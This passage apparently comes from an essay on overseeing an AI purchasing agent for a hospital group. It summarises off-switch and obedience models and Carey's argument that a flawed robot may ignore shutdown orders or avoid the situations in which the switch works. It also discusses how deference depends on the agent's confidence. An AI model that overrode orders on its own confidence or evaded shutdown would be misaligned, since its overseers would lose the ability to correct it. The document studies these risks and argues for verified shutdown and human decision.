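In Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues' *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot has an action in mind but is unsure whether the person would benefit from it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide. Suppose the hospital agent believes that a contract has a 60% chance of gaining the group $100,000 and a 40% chance of losing it $80,000. Signing at once is worth

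0.6 × $100,000 − 0.4 × $80,000 = $28,000

If the director knows whether the contract is good or bad and always chooses correctly, asking her is worth 0.6 × $100,000, or $60,000, because she blocks the contract when it is bad. Her power to refuse therefore helps the agent do its job. It has the same kind of option value as the six-month implant contract.

If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, asking is worth $60,000 − $92,000e, which is better than signing at once unless she is wrong more than about 35% of the time. But if the agent is 95% sure that the contract is good, asking is better only if she is wrong less than about 4% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a different pattern of mistakes, in which people err mostly when little is at stake, but they also conclude that an agent has less reason to defer when it is more certain and the person is less reliable. In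 their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that infers what a person values from a series of orders. If she sometimes gives a poor order, a robot with a correct model of her values can do better by sometimes disobeying than by always obeying. But the model may leave out something she cares about. Suppose the hospital agent's model includes price and delivery time but not how easily nurses can open a packet. If the director rejects a cheap syringe because its packet is hard to open, the agent may treat a good decision as a mistake.

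In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary and still did well. Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot should obey completely at first and compare the orders with its own predictions. If many orders make no sense under its model, the model is probably incomplete and the robot should continue to obey. They conclude that robots should eventually judge which orders to follow but err on the side of obedience for now.

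Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that these arguments fail when the agent contains a mistake, which is when people most need to stop it. In one of his games, there is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the robot's account of what the person values. In half of those cases, the error makes the robot ignore an order to shut down, and the person loses 50 points. This lowers her average result by 2.5 points. Since the most she can gain is 2, she loses on average whatever she does.

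If the robot must shut down when told, regardless of its own calculations, the person can earn 0.9 points on average. This requirement fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works. Carey therefore argues that shutdown should depend on one small, verified component instead of the agent's whole understanding of human values. For the hospital group, that component can be the service that holds the agent's credentials and rejects orders after the grant expires.

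The three models make different assumptions about who can be wrong.

| Model | The person's errors | The agent's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | She knows what she wants but sometimes makes the wrong choice | None, since its probabilities are correct |
| Milli and colleagues | She knows what she wants but sometimes gives a poor order | It may misjudge how reliable she is or miss something she values |
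| Carey | The agent assumes she errs less than 1% of the time | It may be wrong about what she values |

All three judge the outcome by the person's own preferences, so they give an agent no reason to object to a dressing that hurts patients the director does not care about. They also assume that she knows her preferences, so they do not cover a director who approves the 10% goal because she believes the consultant. If the agent finds the consultant's mistake, it should report it and let her decide, since the agent could be wrong.

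### Bringing in other judgements

In January, the group can write down what would show that the goal itself was mistaken, along with its criteria for the agent's performance. For example, it could agree to reconsider the 10% if a new comparison found that similar hospitals pay only 3% less. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking reviewers at important moments what evidence would change their minds, and the director could check her answer against what the group wrote in January. This works best against false beliefs, because a director who never thinks about patients at home will not write a criterion for them.

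An assigned opponent could look for what the director left out. Before each gate, a colleague would spend two days writing the best case for dropping the goal, and the director would have to answer it in writing. The opponent could call the consultant's comparison hospitals and ask how much surgery they do. But the director could easily dismiss an argument from someone whose job is to disagree, and a colleague from the same department may share her assumptions. Two days of work is reasonable for two or three gates a year, but probably too much for every monthly renewal.

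A second principal has more power, because the mandate needs her agreement too. She is there to bring different values as well as a second check, so the chief nurse would be a better choice than the finance director, who also gains from lower spending. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from approving an AI's output should oversee it. If the purchasing director's bonus depends on the savings, she should not be the only judge of the goal. The two principals will sometimes disagree, and the agent cannot follow conflicting mandates. One solution is to let either principal narrow the agent's powers but require both to agree before widening them.

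A hearing brings in the people whom a mistaken goal would harm. Nurses, cleaners and patients could describe the new products before each gate, and the director would have to publish an answer to each serious complaint. Of these remedies, a hearing is the most likely to reveal that the dressing is painful. However, the people who attend may not be typical, and a supplier that has lost a contract has a reason to call its replacement unsafe. The group could also telephone a random sample of patients who have gone home. The director could still listen and change nothing, so a hearing works better if the chief nurse can act on what it reveals.

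### The right to overrule a lawful principal

Even if outsiders are correct about the goal, they may not have the authority to impose their view. The hospital group's board is legally responsible for its money and bears the consequences of its decisions. A panel of outsiders can also be mistaken, can have its own interests, and loses nothing if it stops a good project. An agent that overruled the board would raise a similar problem. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI that replaces a person's value judgements with its own risks disempowering that person, even when the intention is good.

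Most outside reviewers do not need the right to overrule anyone. If a reviewer shows the board that the consultant compared the wrong hospitals, the board has a reason to change its mind, but it still makes the decision. The board also still decides if reviewers have a right to a written answer or to a delay of up to 30 days.

The board can also grant a stronger power itself. If it gives the chief nurse a veto over products that patients use at home, she exercises the board's own authority when she blocks the dressing. But the board could withdraw the veto as soon as she used it. Delaying any withdrawal by 90 days would at least prevent the board from removing the veto just to push through one decision.

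Authority over the group's money also doesn't give anyone the right to injure people. If the dressing causes wounds, patients may have legal claims of their own, and a court or safety regulator may be able to intervene regardless of what the board wants.

The hardest case is a dressing that is safe and lawful but hurts more than the old one. Suppose the patients have described the pain, the chief nurse has objected, and the board has answered them and still wants the saving. The critics can publish their case and try to persuade or replace the board's members. But they have no obvious right to make the decision themselves, and a procedure for renewing an agent's mandate cannot give them one.
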